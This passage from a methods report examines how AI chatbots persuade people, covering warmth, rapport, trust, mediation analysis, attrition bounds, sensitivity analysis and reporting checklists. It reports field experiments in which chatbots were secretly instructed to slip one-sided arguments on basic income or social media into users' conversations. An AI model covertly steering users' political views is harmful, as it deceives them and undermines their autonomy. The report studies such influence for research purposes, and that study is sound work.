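| Warm tone | 4.0 | 8.2 |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, warmth alone reduced its effect by 7.7 points (interval 1.1 to 14.3), and personal references (contextualization) alone reduced it by 7.6. With both, the effect was 3.6 points smaller than the plain assistant's, a difference that chance could explain. The significant direct effects the study reports for warmth and contextualization are therefore negative and apply only when the other feature is absent. They disappear in the usual averages. Averaged over the presence and absence of the other feature, each feature changed persuasion by less than 2 points, and not significantly.

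The mediation analysis found almost no effect through trust because the manipulations hardly changed trust. Participants rated the warm assistants as warmer than the neutral ones, at 5.4 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale. But warmth raised emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on the assistant, by only 0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.16. This makes praise and emojis a poor way to gain emotional trust, at least when the neutral version already seems fairly friendly. The experiment can't show what would happen if an AI did gain that trust.

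Trust in the assistant's competence was highest for the plain version, at 5.1 compared with 4.8 or 4.9 for the others. This suggests that praise and emojis made the assistant seem less serious, but the differences were not significant. Each point of competence trust was associated with 3.5 more points of persuasion, so the 0.2-point gap between the plain and warm assistants would account for only about 0.8 of the 7.7 points lost.

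Although the opinions stayed the same, personal references made the answers 21 words longer, and both features made them easier to read. *Personalized to Persuade* suggests that irrelevant analogies may have diluted the arguments, but that can't explain why the same references did no harm when the tone was warm. People may expect personal remarks from a friendly assistant and find them odd from a neutral one, though this hasn't been tested.

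None of this detectably affected decisions. In each group, between 54% and 60% of the participants who had initially approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. A shift of a few points in confidence may be too small to change many yes-or-no answers.

### Listening, debating or sending one message

The experiments by Argyle and colleagues varied the format of the persuasion more widely. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that nearly 3,700 US adults took part in two experiments, one on immigration and one on what schools teach. Apart from a control group, participants received one of four things:

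- a single generic message;
- a message tailored to their demographics;
- a six-turn debate;
- a motivational interview.

The researchers compared the texts with machine learning and found the same core arguments in all four. Attitudes moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation did better than the generic message, and the motivational interview was often the least effective.

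A motivational interview consists largely of questions and listening, so it should have done well if felt rapport added much to persuasion. But the effects were small, so a one-point advantage, which would be hard to detect, would be a quarter or more of the whole effect. As in deep canvassing, the questions also leave less room for argument, so the weak result could combine a gain from rapport with a loss from presenting less argument.

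*Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) tested chatbots that argued against people's most polarized political views in different styles. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, one chatbot was firm and direct, another accepted different views and asked questions, and a third talked about something nonpolitical. Among the 1,035 US adults in the two experiments, those who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than those who had the nonpolitical chat. That difference reflects argument and manner together, so isolating the effect of manner requires comparing the firm chatbot with the accepting one.

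The people in these experiments talked to an AI once, usually for a few minutes, and had no reason to expect to talk to it again. Someone who has confided in the same chatbot for months may feel a rapport that no prompt can produce in a first conversation. The weak effects of manner are good evidence about tone in brief encounters, but little evidence about these longer relationships.

### How much trust is reasonable

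A difference between two labels doesn't show which group trusted the source too much. Deciding that requires a standard for how far people should change their minds, and Bayes' theorem provides one. If H is a claim and a source reports that it is true, then

P(H | report) = P(report | H) × P(H) / [P(report | H) × P(H) + P(report | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the listener's belief before the report. The other two terms on the right are the chances of hearing this report if the claim is true and if it is false, and both depend on the source.

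Suppose a listener starts at 50%. A reliable source endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, while an unreliable source endorses half of each. If the listener thinks there is an 80% chance that the source is reliable, the probability of an endorsement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 when the claim is true and 0.18 when it is false, so an endorsement should raise belief to 82%. If a label lowers the listener's estimate that the source is reliable to 60%, belief should rise only to 74%. This 8-point difference is reasonable if sources with the label really are that much less likely to be reliable.

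*Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (Karabelnicoff and Madsen, 2025) compared such a model with people's judgments of workplace emails. The researchers recruited 308 professionals and analyzed the answers of 232, after excluding those who left the survey incomplete, failed attention checks or gave a starting belief of complete certainty, which Bayes' theorem cannot change. Participants read four exchanges in which an employee asked a colleague for advice. Before and after reading each exchange, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the employee was to follow the advice. The colleague was either reliable or unreliable, and supported the advice with either data or personal opinion. People wrote all the emails, but for half of the participants every email ended with "(Edited by ChatGPT)".

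A reliable sender raised the rating by 20.9 points compared with an unreliable one, and a strong argument raised it by 18.7 points compared with a weak one. The ChatGPT label lowered the rating by 7.2 points but did not detectably change the effect of reliability or argument strength.

This pattern is hard to explain as a judgment about reliability. Suppose the label reduced the perceived chance that a sender was reliable by a quarter. A sender at 80% would fall to 60% and lose 8 points in the example above, while a sender at 20% would fall to 15% and lose only 2. The penalty should then be larger for senders whom people already trusted. The study found no sign of this, although a study of its size could miss a moderate difference. Readers may instead have marked down every labeled email by a similar amount.

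The model's predictions correlated with people's final ratings, with an R-squared of 0.87 without the label and 0.86 with it. But R-squared measures only how closely predictions and ratings rise and fall together, so it would be the same if everyone's ratings were 10 points too high. That is why the model could fit both groups about equally well even though their average responses differed by 7 points. To judge whether people trust too much, an evaluator has to compare the values of the predicted and actual ratings.

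The model's values for reliability and argument strength came from ratings by 70 people in a pilot study. The comparison therefore tests whether people respond consistently to how reliable a sender seems, not whether the sender is actually that reliable. Participants also predicted what another employee would do, which may differ from what would convince the participants themselves.

### Giving the AI a track record

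Researchers can compare trust with accuracy if they control how often the AI is right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, and then gave them an AI's advice on five. In an experiment with 420 students, the AI was either right or wrong about all of the first four questions. Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others didn't. The AI gave its advice either in a conversation or as a bare statement of the answer, so the experiment varied trust and argument independently.

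The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students adopted it.

| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Bare answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

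Whether argument and trust reinforce each other can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. With feedback, a good record added 46 percentage points to the effect of a conversation and 19 to the effect of a bare answer, so on this scale trust seems to matter more when there is an argument. The difference is much smaller on the odds scale, which the researchers used for their main test. A good record multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 7.6 in conversation and 5.2 without it, and the interaction was not significant. An evaluator should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

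Without feedback, the AI's track record made no significant difference. The AI had been right or wrong just as often as it was with feedback, but students had little way of knowing it. Varying an AI's accuracy manipulates trust only if people can see how accurate it is.

The 67% may reflect reasonable trust in the AI, even though these students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. A simple rule estimates an adviser's accuracy as (correct answers + 1)/(all answers + 2), which gives 5/6 after four correct answers out of four. In a Bayesian calculation, a student's answer that really had a 95% chance of being right would still have a 79% chance after this adviser disagreed, so the student should keep it. But each student had answered two of the first four questions confidently and wrongly. By the same simple rule, students who got feedback had reason to put the accuracy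 of their confident answers at 3/6, or 50%. Following the AI was then the better bet, although it led them to the wrong answer.

People's trust in a bad adviser is harder to defend. In another experiment with feedback, Jones and colleagues used questions on which students were unsure of their answers. After the AI had been wrong on all four previous questions, 61% still adopted its answer to the fifth, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance. The rule puts such an adviser's accuracy at 1/6, so on a question with two options, a student with no view of their own should choose the answer that the AI argues against. The conversation persuaded many students to choose the AI's answer instead.

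## Studying long conversations and repeated contact

In a conversation, rapport, argument and attitude can all change one another. Suppose a participant talks with the new model for three turns:

1. The model opens with a statistic and a friendly remark. She warms to it a little and finds the statistic fairly convincing.
2. Because she likes the model, she admits that the policy's cost worries her. The model answers that objection, which it wouldn't otherwise have known about. She now agrees with more of what it says, so she likes it more.
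3. A bored participant would have left by now. She stays and hears another argument.

In a long conversation, a participant's rapport with an AI can affect which arguments she hears and how many, and changing her mind can increase that rapport. The arguments can also affect how people see the AI. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, for example, participants rated an AI that promoted a conspiracy theory as more collaborative than one that debunked it.

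### Why one rating at the end isn't enough

Suppose the evaluator could measure rapport and attitude halfway through (R₁ and Y₁) and at the end (R₂ and Y₂), and that these equations describe cause and effect:

R₁ = 3 + T + variation between people (variance 1)

Y₁ = 47 + 2T + R₁ + variation (variance 3)

R₂ = 4 + 0.5T + 0.5(Y₁ − 50) + variation (variance 1)

Y₂ = Y₁ + 3T + R₂ + variation (variance 6)

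The final averages are again 4 and 6 for rapport and 54 and 62 for ratings. An evaluator who has only the final measurements will find that each point of rapport predicts 2 points of attitude and estimate an indirect effect of 2 × 2 = 4 points. The true indirect effect is 3 points, which the next method recovers.

Now suppose that rapport affects nobody's attitude, and people simply like an AI more when they end up agreeing with it:

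R₂ = −9.5 + 0.25Y₂ + variation (variance 1)

If final attitudes have the same averages and spread as before, and all the variation is normally distributed, both processes will produce the same distribution of final measurements, so a larger sample can't distinguish them. The evaluator will again estimate 4 points, although the true indirect effect is now zero.

### The g-formula for longitudinal mediation

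Halfway measurements help, but adding them to a regression doesn't solve the problem. The halfway attitude is a treatment-induced confounder, because the AI changes it and it affects both later rapport and the final attitude. HIV researchers face similar feedback, since a patient's CD4 cell count, a measure of immune strength, predicts both later treatment and survival, and earlier treatment changes the count. *gfoRmula* (2019) describes software that handles such cases with Robins's g-formula, which models each stage from everything before it.

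VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2017), in *Mediation analysis with time varying exposures and mediators*, extended the g-formula to mediation. Their method estimates interventional effects, because feedback generally makes it impossible to identify the natural ones. One way to apply it is by simulation:

1. Model how rapport and attitude at each stage depend on the assigned AI and on everything earlier.
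2. Simulate conversations with the old model and save each person's whole series of rapport levels. Do the same for the new model.
3. Simulate conversations with the new model again, but give each person a series drawn at random from those of similar people who talked with the old one. Let attitudes develop accordingly.
4. Compare the average final attitude with the averages when each model has rapport series drawn from its own conversations.

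In the first set of equations, step 3 gives a halfway attitude of 47 + 2 + 3 = 52 and a final attitude of 52 + 3 + 4 = 59. The indirect effect is 62 − 59 = 3 points and the direct effect is 59 − 54 = 5 points.

One of the 3 points may have started with an argument. The new model's other features, such as better evidence, directly raise the halfway attitude by 2 points. This raises final rapport by 1 point, which raises the final attitude by 1 more point. An evaluator who wants to credit argument with all its later effects should report that point separately.

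The simulation has to draw each person's whole series of rapport levels at once. Suppose that, over three turns, one person in ten never feels rapport, everyone else feels some at every turn, and only those who never feel any ignore the argument. If the evaluator drew each turn separately, only one simulated person in 1,000 would never feel rapport, and this route through rapport would almost disappear.

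The method extends the second part of sequential ignorability to every stage, so at each one rapport must be as good as random among people with the same AI and the same recorded history. The evaluator also has to decide whether rapport changes before or after attitude within a turn, and asking about both at every turn would disrupt the conversation. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen warn that the many models the method requires can be hard to make compatible, and offer a weighting method that needs fewer. Miles's objection to interventional effects still applies.

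Rapport may also matter more early in a conversation than later. *Estimation and inference for the mediation effect in a time-varying mediation model* (Cai, Coffman and colleagues, 2022) uses repeated measurements to estimate an indirect effect that can change over time.

### Randomizing the instruction at each turn

An evaluator can avoid some of these assumptions by randomizing what the AI does at every turn. Researchers who study health apps call this a micro-randomized trial. Their apps decide at random, many times for each person, whether to send a prompt such as a reminder to walk. In a persuasion study, software could randomly choose a warm or neutral instruction before each reply. Three turns give eight possible sequences, but the evaluator doesn't need a large group for each one. With 800 participants, about 400 would get the warm instruction at any given turn, as long as nobody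 dropped out.

The results would show when in a conversation warmth matters. If a warm first reply adds 2 points to the final attitude score and a warm third reply adds nothing, early warmth may work by changing the rest of the conversation, perhaps because people reveal more of their doubts. The evaluator could also randomize whether the first reply includes evidence and measure rapport after the second. This would test whether good arguments make people like the AI, without relying on ratings taken at the end.

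The design has several requirements:

- The software must record the probability of each instruction. If that probability depends on the conversation, for example because hostile participants get more warmth, the analysis has to weight for it.
- The instruction must change only the intended channel. An AI can also see its own earlier replies, so it may stay warm after the software tells it to be neutral.
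- To estimate immediate effects, the evaluator needs an outcome after each turn. People's next messages might provide one without a survey question.

The estimated effect of warmth at turn three also depends on the earlier turns, half of which were warm in this experiment, so it may differ after two neutral replies. The software randomizes the instructions, not the rapport people feel, so estimating an indirect effect through rapport still requires the usual assumptions.

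### People who leave early

Analyzing only people who finish the conversation can create a false effect or hide a real one. Suppose 1,000 people talk with each of two models, one old and one new. Half are open to a policy and would rate it 70 at the end, and half are closed to it and would rate it 50. Neither the model nor rapport changes these ratings. Among both open and closed people, 80% like the new model and 40% like the old one. The only people who leave before the end are those who dislike the model and are closed to the policy.

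| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave early | 300 | 100 |
| Finish, open to the policy | 500 | 500 |
| Finish, closed to it | 200 | 400 |
| Average rating among finishers | 64.3 | 61.1 |
| Average rating if everyone answered | 60 | 60 |

Among finishers, the new model seems 3.2 points less persuasive because it kept more of the people who disagreed with it. Rapport also wrongly appears to lower ratings by 10 points. Everyone who disliked the AI but finished was open to the policy, so their average rating is 70, compared with 60 for finishers who liked the AI.

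The best remedy is to ask people who leave the conversation for a final rating anyway. If they don't answer, the evaluator can calculate bounds on the effect. Missing ratings could be anywhere from 0 to 100, which puts the new model's average between 55 and 65 and the old one's between 45 and 75, so the effect could be anywhere from −20 to +20 points. If the evaluator had good reason to think that the missing ratings were between 40 and 60, the range would narrow to −4 to +4.

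Another approach assumes that everyone who would finish with the old model would also finish with the new one. In that case, 200 of the new model's 900 finishers stayed only because they got that model. The evaluator doesn't know which 200, so she calculates the new model's average rating twice, once without the 200 highest ratings and once without the 200 lowest, and compares each average with the old model's. This gives an effect between −5.7 and 0 for people who would finish with either model. These bounds apply to the total effect, and bounds on an indirect effect would usually be wider.

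If someone leaves a conversation after turn three, there is no rapport at turn eight to measure. Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients die before a planned measurement. In *Mediation analysis of time‐to‐event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators*, Vansteelandt, Linder and colleagues (2019) developed a method for trials that randomize treatment once and measure the mediator at repeated visits, a design close to a study that assigns each person one AI. According to *Efficient and flexible causal mediation with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders* (2022), interventional effects avoid some, but not all, of the problems that death causes for natural effects.

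Selection can be a serious problem in studies that last for weeks. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had Italian adults discuss the same topic with an AI once a week for four weeks. They invited 2,545 people, of whom 814 completed all four conversations, and analyzed 770. People who were put off by the AI may have been less likely to finish. Participants who trusted AI more reported changing their opinions more, but the study didn't randomize trust. It measured trust before each conversation, and from the second week on those measurements could also reflect earlier conversations.

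To test whether a relationship makes arguments more persuasive, an evaluator could randomly assign people to a plain AI or one built to form relationships. Both AIs would avoid discussing a chosen policy for a month and then present the same case for it. People who had stopped using their AI would still need to give a final rating of the policy.

### Engagement as a gate

An argument that nobody hears has no effect, so engagement acts as a gate:

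average effect = share of people who hear the argument × average effect on those who hear it

In November 2026, Tadepalli argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. A week later, Velez and colleagues published their eight-week field experiment, which helps explain why.

One study recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a purpose-built chatbot. After four weeks, the study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In the stealth group of 1,422, the chatbot argued against people's views on universal basic income at most once per conversation, and in only a sentence or two. The others used an unmodified version, and 632 of them then had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

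The stealth effect was 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval from just below zero to 0.069), and the overt conversation's effect was 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). On a proposal to pay every adult citizen about $1,500 a month, the stealth effect amounted to 1 percentage point of support and the overt effect to 21. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so differences in dropout are unlikely to explain the gap.

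The stealth effect was smaller than the overt one partly because the chatbot had few openings to raise basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks it had raised the subject with only a third of the group, so the researchers gave all participants an economics news story and suggested topics that created more openings. By the end, the stealth instruction had increased the share of people who heard the intended side of the argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected attitudes only through those conversations, its effect on the people it reached was the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations divided by 0.51, or about 0.07. Reaching everyone might therefore have doubled the average effect, but only to about a fifth of the overt effect.

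The stealth arguments were also much shorter. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Some of their effect may have faded before the final survey. Among people who had a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, although these people were not a random group. Hearing more of these arguments didn't seem to increase their effect. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further.

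In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues gave participants an incentive to discuss social media and secretly told the chatbot either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The topic and instructions differed from those in the later test, so the comparison is rough, but hidden persuasion can work when the subject comes up.

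### What this means for the channels

Paid surveys also pay people to have the conversation whether or not they would choose to, so they can miss much of rapport's effect. Suppose an argument moves everyone who hears it by 8 points, whether the AI is warm or neutral. A paid survey would correctly find that warmth adds nothing once the conversation begins. But if 10% of people discuss the policy with a neutral AI in daily use and 20% do so with a warm one, the average effects across all users are 0.8 and 1.6 points. Warmth then accounts for half of the warm AI's influence. An evaluator shouldn't apply a paid survey's split between channels to daily use without also measuring how each channel affects who has the conversation.

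The field experiment can't separate the effects of evidence and warmth because it didn't vary them independently. The stealth and overt conversations differed in length, openness and timing, and used different chatbots, so the tenfold gap doesn't estimate the effect of any one channel.

It also provides little evidence about trust. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, but no comparison group used an unfamiliar chatbot. The stealth effect was 0.060 among people who already trusted the chatbot and 0.021 among the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38).

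Persuasion may itself lead people to stop using a chatbot. People in the stealth group rated the chatbot as more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and were less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). They didn't send detectably fewer messages, but the researchers paid everyone for each week with at least ten conversations. Without that payment, some might have left.

### What mediates a lasting effect

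Velez and colleagues canceled a planned second follow-up, so their experiment can't show how long the overt effect lasted. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues ran an experiment in which an AI supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. To study persistence, they contacted participants again more than a month later, and 84% returned.

The supplement to Lin and colleagues' paper includes a mediation analysis of this follow-up. The mediator is the participant's attitude immediately after the conversation, so the analysis measures how much of the initial change lasted, not whether argument or rapport made it last. Each point of immediate change in candidate preference predicted 0.34 points of change at follow-up (interval 0.23 to 0.44). The indirect effect was 0.82 points on a 100-point scale (0.44 to 1.38). Assuming that everyone who didn't return had gone back to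 their original view lowered these figures to 0.25 and 0.72.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational. They consider confounding unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. But random error in the ratings could make an effect seem to last. Someone who accidentally gives too low a first rating will tend to give higher ones both after the conversation and a month later.

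Suppose that 90% of the variation in ratings reflects stable opinions and 10% is random error on each occasion. Suppose also that the AI moves everyone by 2.4 points, roughly the immediate effect that Lin and colleagues' figures imply. Even if this effect disappeared within the month, each point of immediate change would predict 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 points at follow-up, after adjustment for the first rating. The analysis would produce a lasting indirect effect of 2.4 × 0.47 = 1.1 points and a direct effect of −1.1 points that cancels it. The simulations that Lin and colleagues used to support their method had no random error in the first two ratings, so they couldn't reveal this problem.

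Comparing the randomized groups at follow-up avoids this problem but is less precise. In that comparison, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, and this remaining effect was not significantly different from zero. In an exploratory analysis, people who had talked with the pro-Harris AI were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her (interval 0.4 to 5.5), while the pro-Trump AI had no detectable lasting effect on intentions to vote for him. To learn which channel's effects last, an evaluator would have to randomize evidence and warmth separately and compare all the groups again weeks later.

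## Testing robustness, setting the sample size and reporting the result

An unmeasured trait may make people both feel more rapport with the AI and agree with it more. No test on the data can show whether this happened, but an evaluator can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong the trait's effects would have to be to change the conclusion.

The earlier example in which rapport had no effect is a good test case because we know the right answer. Agreeable people felt more rapport and also gave higher ratings, so the regression estimated an indirect effect of 2 points when the true one was zero.

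### Bias formulas

In a linear model without interactions, the bias in the indirect effect is a product of three numbers:

bias = AI's effect on rapport × confounder's effect on attitude × confounder's slope on rapport within an arm

The new model raised rapport by 2 points, and each unit of agreeableness added 2 points to the rating. Within an arm, people who felt one more point of rapport were on average half a unit more agreeable, so the slope is 0.5. The bias is therefore 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 points, which is the whole estimate. The estimate of the direct effect is too low by the same amount.

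Randomization lets the evaluator estimate the AI's effect on rapport, but they have to guess the other two numbers. If agreeableness added only 1 point to the rating, for example, the bias would be 1 point and half of the estimate would remain. The formula also shows that this kind of bias is small when the AI hardly changes the mediator.

Such formulas require a specific model of the confounder. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, derive a limit on the error from confounding that needs fewer assumptions and applies to differences between averages. The limit depends on how much average ratings vary with the confounder and on how unevenly the confounder is spread across levels of rapport. Suppose average ratings vary with agreeableness by a standard deviation of 2 points, and no level of agreeableness is more than twice as common among people with a given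 rapport as in their arm overall. Confounding can then shift the average rating at that level of rapport by at most √(2² × (2 − 1)) = 2 points. The in-between outcome needs one such correction for each arm, so it could be wrong by up to 4 points.

### The correlation parameter

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto express confounding as a single number, ρ (rho). It is the correlation between the error terms in the equations for rapport and attitude, where the attitude equation includes rapport's true effect. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. For any other value, the indirect effect is

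b × (s_Y / s_R) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Here b is the AI's effect on rapport, s_Y and s_R are the standard deviations of attitude and rapport within arms, and r is the correlation between attitude and rapport within arms. The indirect effect is zero exactly when ρ equals r.

If attitudes have a standard deviation of 20 within arms, r is 2/(1.41 × 20), or about 0.07. The estimates are then:

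| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect in points |
|---|---|
| −0.07 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.035 | 1 |
| 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.14 | −2 |

The usual analysis reports only the row for zero. The true value in this example is 0.07, but the data give no reason to prefer one row over another. Imai and colleagues prove that, without the assumption about the mediator, their linear model is consistent with any ρ between −1 and 1 and with an indirect effect of any size.

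A correlation of 0.07 is small enough that one survey trait could plausibly produce it, as could several weaker ones together. It is the product of the confounder's correlations with the unexplained part of rapport and the unexplained part of attitude. For agreeableness, these are 0.71 and 0.1. A trait equally related to both would need a correlation of about 0.27 with each, and would then explain 7% of the variance in each.

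To judge how much an unmeasured trait could plausibly change the indirect effect, the evaluator can leave out measured traits, such as prior trust in AI, one at a time. If leaving one out changes the indirect effect by a point, an unmeasured trait might do the same.

The value of ρ that removes an effect also depends on what the analysis adjusts for. Suppose the evaluator adjusts for starting attitude, which explains 64% of the variation in final attitude but is unrelated to rapport or agreeableness. The unexplained standard deviation falls from 20 to 12, and the threshold for ρ rises from 0.07 to 0.12. The higher threshold doesn't make the result more robust to agreeableness, because the ρ that agreeableness produces also rises to 0.12 and still removes the effect.

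In the Ku Klux Klan news experiment, Imai and colleagues estimated a negative indirect effect through concern for public order. They found that ρ would have to be below −0.68 to reverse the effect's sign. Conservatism probably increases both that concern and tolerance for the Klan, which would make ρ positive and the true indirect effect even more negative than estimated. A sensitivity analysis is more informative when the evaluator can say whether the likely confounders would make ρ positive or negative.

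The ρ at which an estimated indirect effect reaches zero adds little if the effect's confidence interval already includes zero assuming no confounding. This was true of three indirect effects in *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes*, a study of the distribution of Australian doctors, where the estimates reached zero at a ρ of about 0.10.

This method doesn't cover confounders that the AI changes, such as engagement, but VanderWeele and Chiba's *Sensitivity analysis for direct and indirect effects* does.

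### Mediational E-values

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed the E-value for studies that don't randomize the treatment. It is a threshold, expressed as a risk ratio. If a confounder's links with the treatment and with the outcome are both weaker than the E-value, that confounder can't account for the whole association between the two. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1:

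E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A mediational E-value applies the E-value formula to an indirect or direct effect. Researchers usually interpret it as the confounder's association with the mediator (here, rapport) and the outcome. This is an approximation, because the formula strictly uses the confounder's association with the AI among people with the same rapport, which is usually weaker than its association with rapport itself.

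To calculate an E-value for an outcome such as a 0–100 rating, the evaluator divides the effect by the outcome's standard deviation and converts the result to an approximate risk ratio (RR). Here the indirect effect is 2 points and the standard deviation is 20, so the effect is 0.1 standard deviations. The RR is then about exp(0.91 × 0.1) = 1.10, and the E-value is about 1.4. With 10,000 participants, the 95% interval for the indirect effect would run from about 1.4 to 2.6 points, and the E-value for its lower limit would be about 1.3.

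VanderWeele and Ding note that twofold or threefold effects are fairly uncommon in biomedical and social research, though they don't propose a cutoff. An E-value of 1.4 is well below 2. *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours*, a randomized trial with Australian adolescents, found E-values from 1.29 to 1.57 for most of its significant direct and indirect effects and warned that confounding might explain those effects. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older German workers, found E-values for indirect effects of 1.92 among women and 3.06 among men.

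An E-value means more in a study that has already adjusted for the obvious confounders, because any unmeasured confounder would have to act in addition to them. It doesn't account for measurement error, dropout or selective reporting. In this example it also adds no evidence beyond the ρ of 0.07, since both come from the same estimate.

Evaluators should also test null results, by calculating how much confounding would be needed to hide an effect of a given size. If the estimated indirect effect is zero and the true one is 2 points, the E-value is again about 1.4. A near-zero estimate for trust is therefore no more robust to confounding than a 2-point estimate for rapport.

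### A conversation experiment with no control transcripts

In *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation through Text*, Tierney and Volfovsky (2021) analyzed an experiment that paired Democrats and Republicans for anonymous conversations about gun control or immigration. Polarization fell by 0.156 standard deviations more among those who talked than in a control group that had no conversation. The researchers wanted to know whether polite partners were part of the reason.

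Software identified signs of politeness, such as expressions of gratitude, in the messages each person received. Among 819 people who completed at least ten exchanges, one standard deviation more politeness was associated with 0.069 standard deviations more depolarization. But the control group received no messages, so the researchers couldn't estimate the conversation's effect on politeness, which they would need to calculate an indirect effect.

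They therefore tried a range of values for it:

1. Predict how polite a partner each control participant would have had, using the link between demographics and politeness in the conversation group. This sets the conversation's effect on politeness to zero.
2. Lower the control group's predicted values by a fixed amount.
3. Recalculate the indirect effect and its confidence interval.
4. Repeat with larger amounts until the indirect effect would account for the entire total effect.

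The indirect effect became statistically significant when the assumed difference in politeness reached 0.09 standard deviations. At that point, the indirect effect was about 4% of the total effect. If the difference were 0.23 standard deviations, as large as the gap between the two topics, the indirect effect would be about 10% of the total. Politeness would therefore be a minor channel unless conversations changed it a lot.

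This analysis varies the treatment's effect on the mediator but assumes that politeness causes depolarization. Tierney and Volfovsky acknowledge that this link may be confounded, since friendly participants may both get polite replies and be readier to change their views. By Imai and colleagues' method, a ρ of only about 0.07 would remove the link. The estimate of the total effect also has a weakness, because it compares people who completed their conversations with a control group that had none to complete.

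The procedure could help an evaluator whose control group chatted about autumn or had no chat. It also requires assuming that the mediator would have affected the control group in the same way as the treatment group. Comparing two persuaders avoids the need for this assumption, because both arms then produce transcripts.

Tierney and Volfovsky chose politeness based on earlier research. When they used topic models to search the transcripts for other features, only three topics were significant across all the models, and about two would be expected by chance. One of the three consisted mainly of words about immigration, a subject the researchers had assigned. These results are a good reason to name the text features in advance.

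### How many participants a study needs

To compare two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance test and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With a standard deviation of 20, detecting a total effect of 8 points takes about 100 people per arm (15.7 × (20/8)²).

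Single channels have smaller effects. In the earlier two-by-two experiment, warmth added 1 point without evidence and 2 points with it, an average of 1.5. Detecting that average takes about 2,800 people with a warm AI and 2,800 with a neutral one. Detecting the 1-point interaction takes about 12,500 people in each of the four cells. That is nine times as many people in total, because the interaction is smaller than the average effect and its standard error is twice as large for the same sample size.

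A good measure taken before the conversation reduces these numbers. If it has a correlation of 0.8 with the final rating, it explains 0.8² = 64% of the variation, and the study needs only 36% as many people:

| Effect to detect | Total participants without the measure | Total with it |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of 8 points | 200 | 70 |
| Average warmth effect of 1.5 points | 5,600 | 2,000 |
| Interaction of 1 point | 50,000 | 18,000 |

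The saving falls quickly as the correlation gets weaker. At 0.5, it is only 25%.

These calculations assume that the AI follows its instructions. If it is warm in only half of the conversations where it should be, the difference between the arms is half as large and the study needs four times as many people. An evaluator who expects no effect should plan for a narrow confidence interval instead. With the same pre-treatment measure, about 1,100 people in each half of the sample would be enough to estimate the average effect of warmth to within 1 point.

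A power calculation for a measured mediator shows only how many people it takes to detect an association, so it can make measuring rapport look less demanding than randomizing warmth. In the confounding example, about 1,600 people in total would give an 80% chance of a significant indirect effect, even without a pre-treatment measure. The true effect is zero, so a study of that size would mostly make the evaluator more confident in a mistake.

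### What to preregister and report

*A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses of Randomized Trials and Observational Studies* (2021) presents a checklist called AGReMA. Lee, Cashin and colleagues developed it with a panel of experts after reviews found that mediation studies often left out important details. The full checklist has 25 items for papers mainly about mediation, and a short form has nine for papers where mediation is secondary. AGReMA covers how a study is reported, not how well it was designed.

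The list below adapts the guideline to AI persuasion. Its items on the comparison arm, the checks on every channel and the details of the AI go beyond the guideline.

| Item | Before the study | In the report |
|---|---|---|
| Effect chosen | Its name and formula, and whether the aim is to test or estimate it | The effect in points with its interval, and any departure from the plan |
| Comparison arm | What the other AI or control task will give participants | The total effect compared with that arm |
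| Order of mediators | A diagram of the assumed causes, including confounders the AI may change, and a rule for shared paths | Results under any other plausible order |
| Measurement | Wording and order of questions, and rules for coding transcripts | When each measurement took place, its reliability, and whether coders knew the arm |
| Checks on every channel | Which channels each instruction should change and which it should not | Each arm's effect on argument, rapport, trust and engagement, with intervals |
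| Sample size | The smallest effect of interest, the expected standard deviation and the power | How many people started, left early and entered the analysis in each arm |
| Sensitivity | The method, and the measured traits that will serve as benchmarks | The amount of confounding that would bring the estimate, and its interval, to zero |
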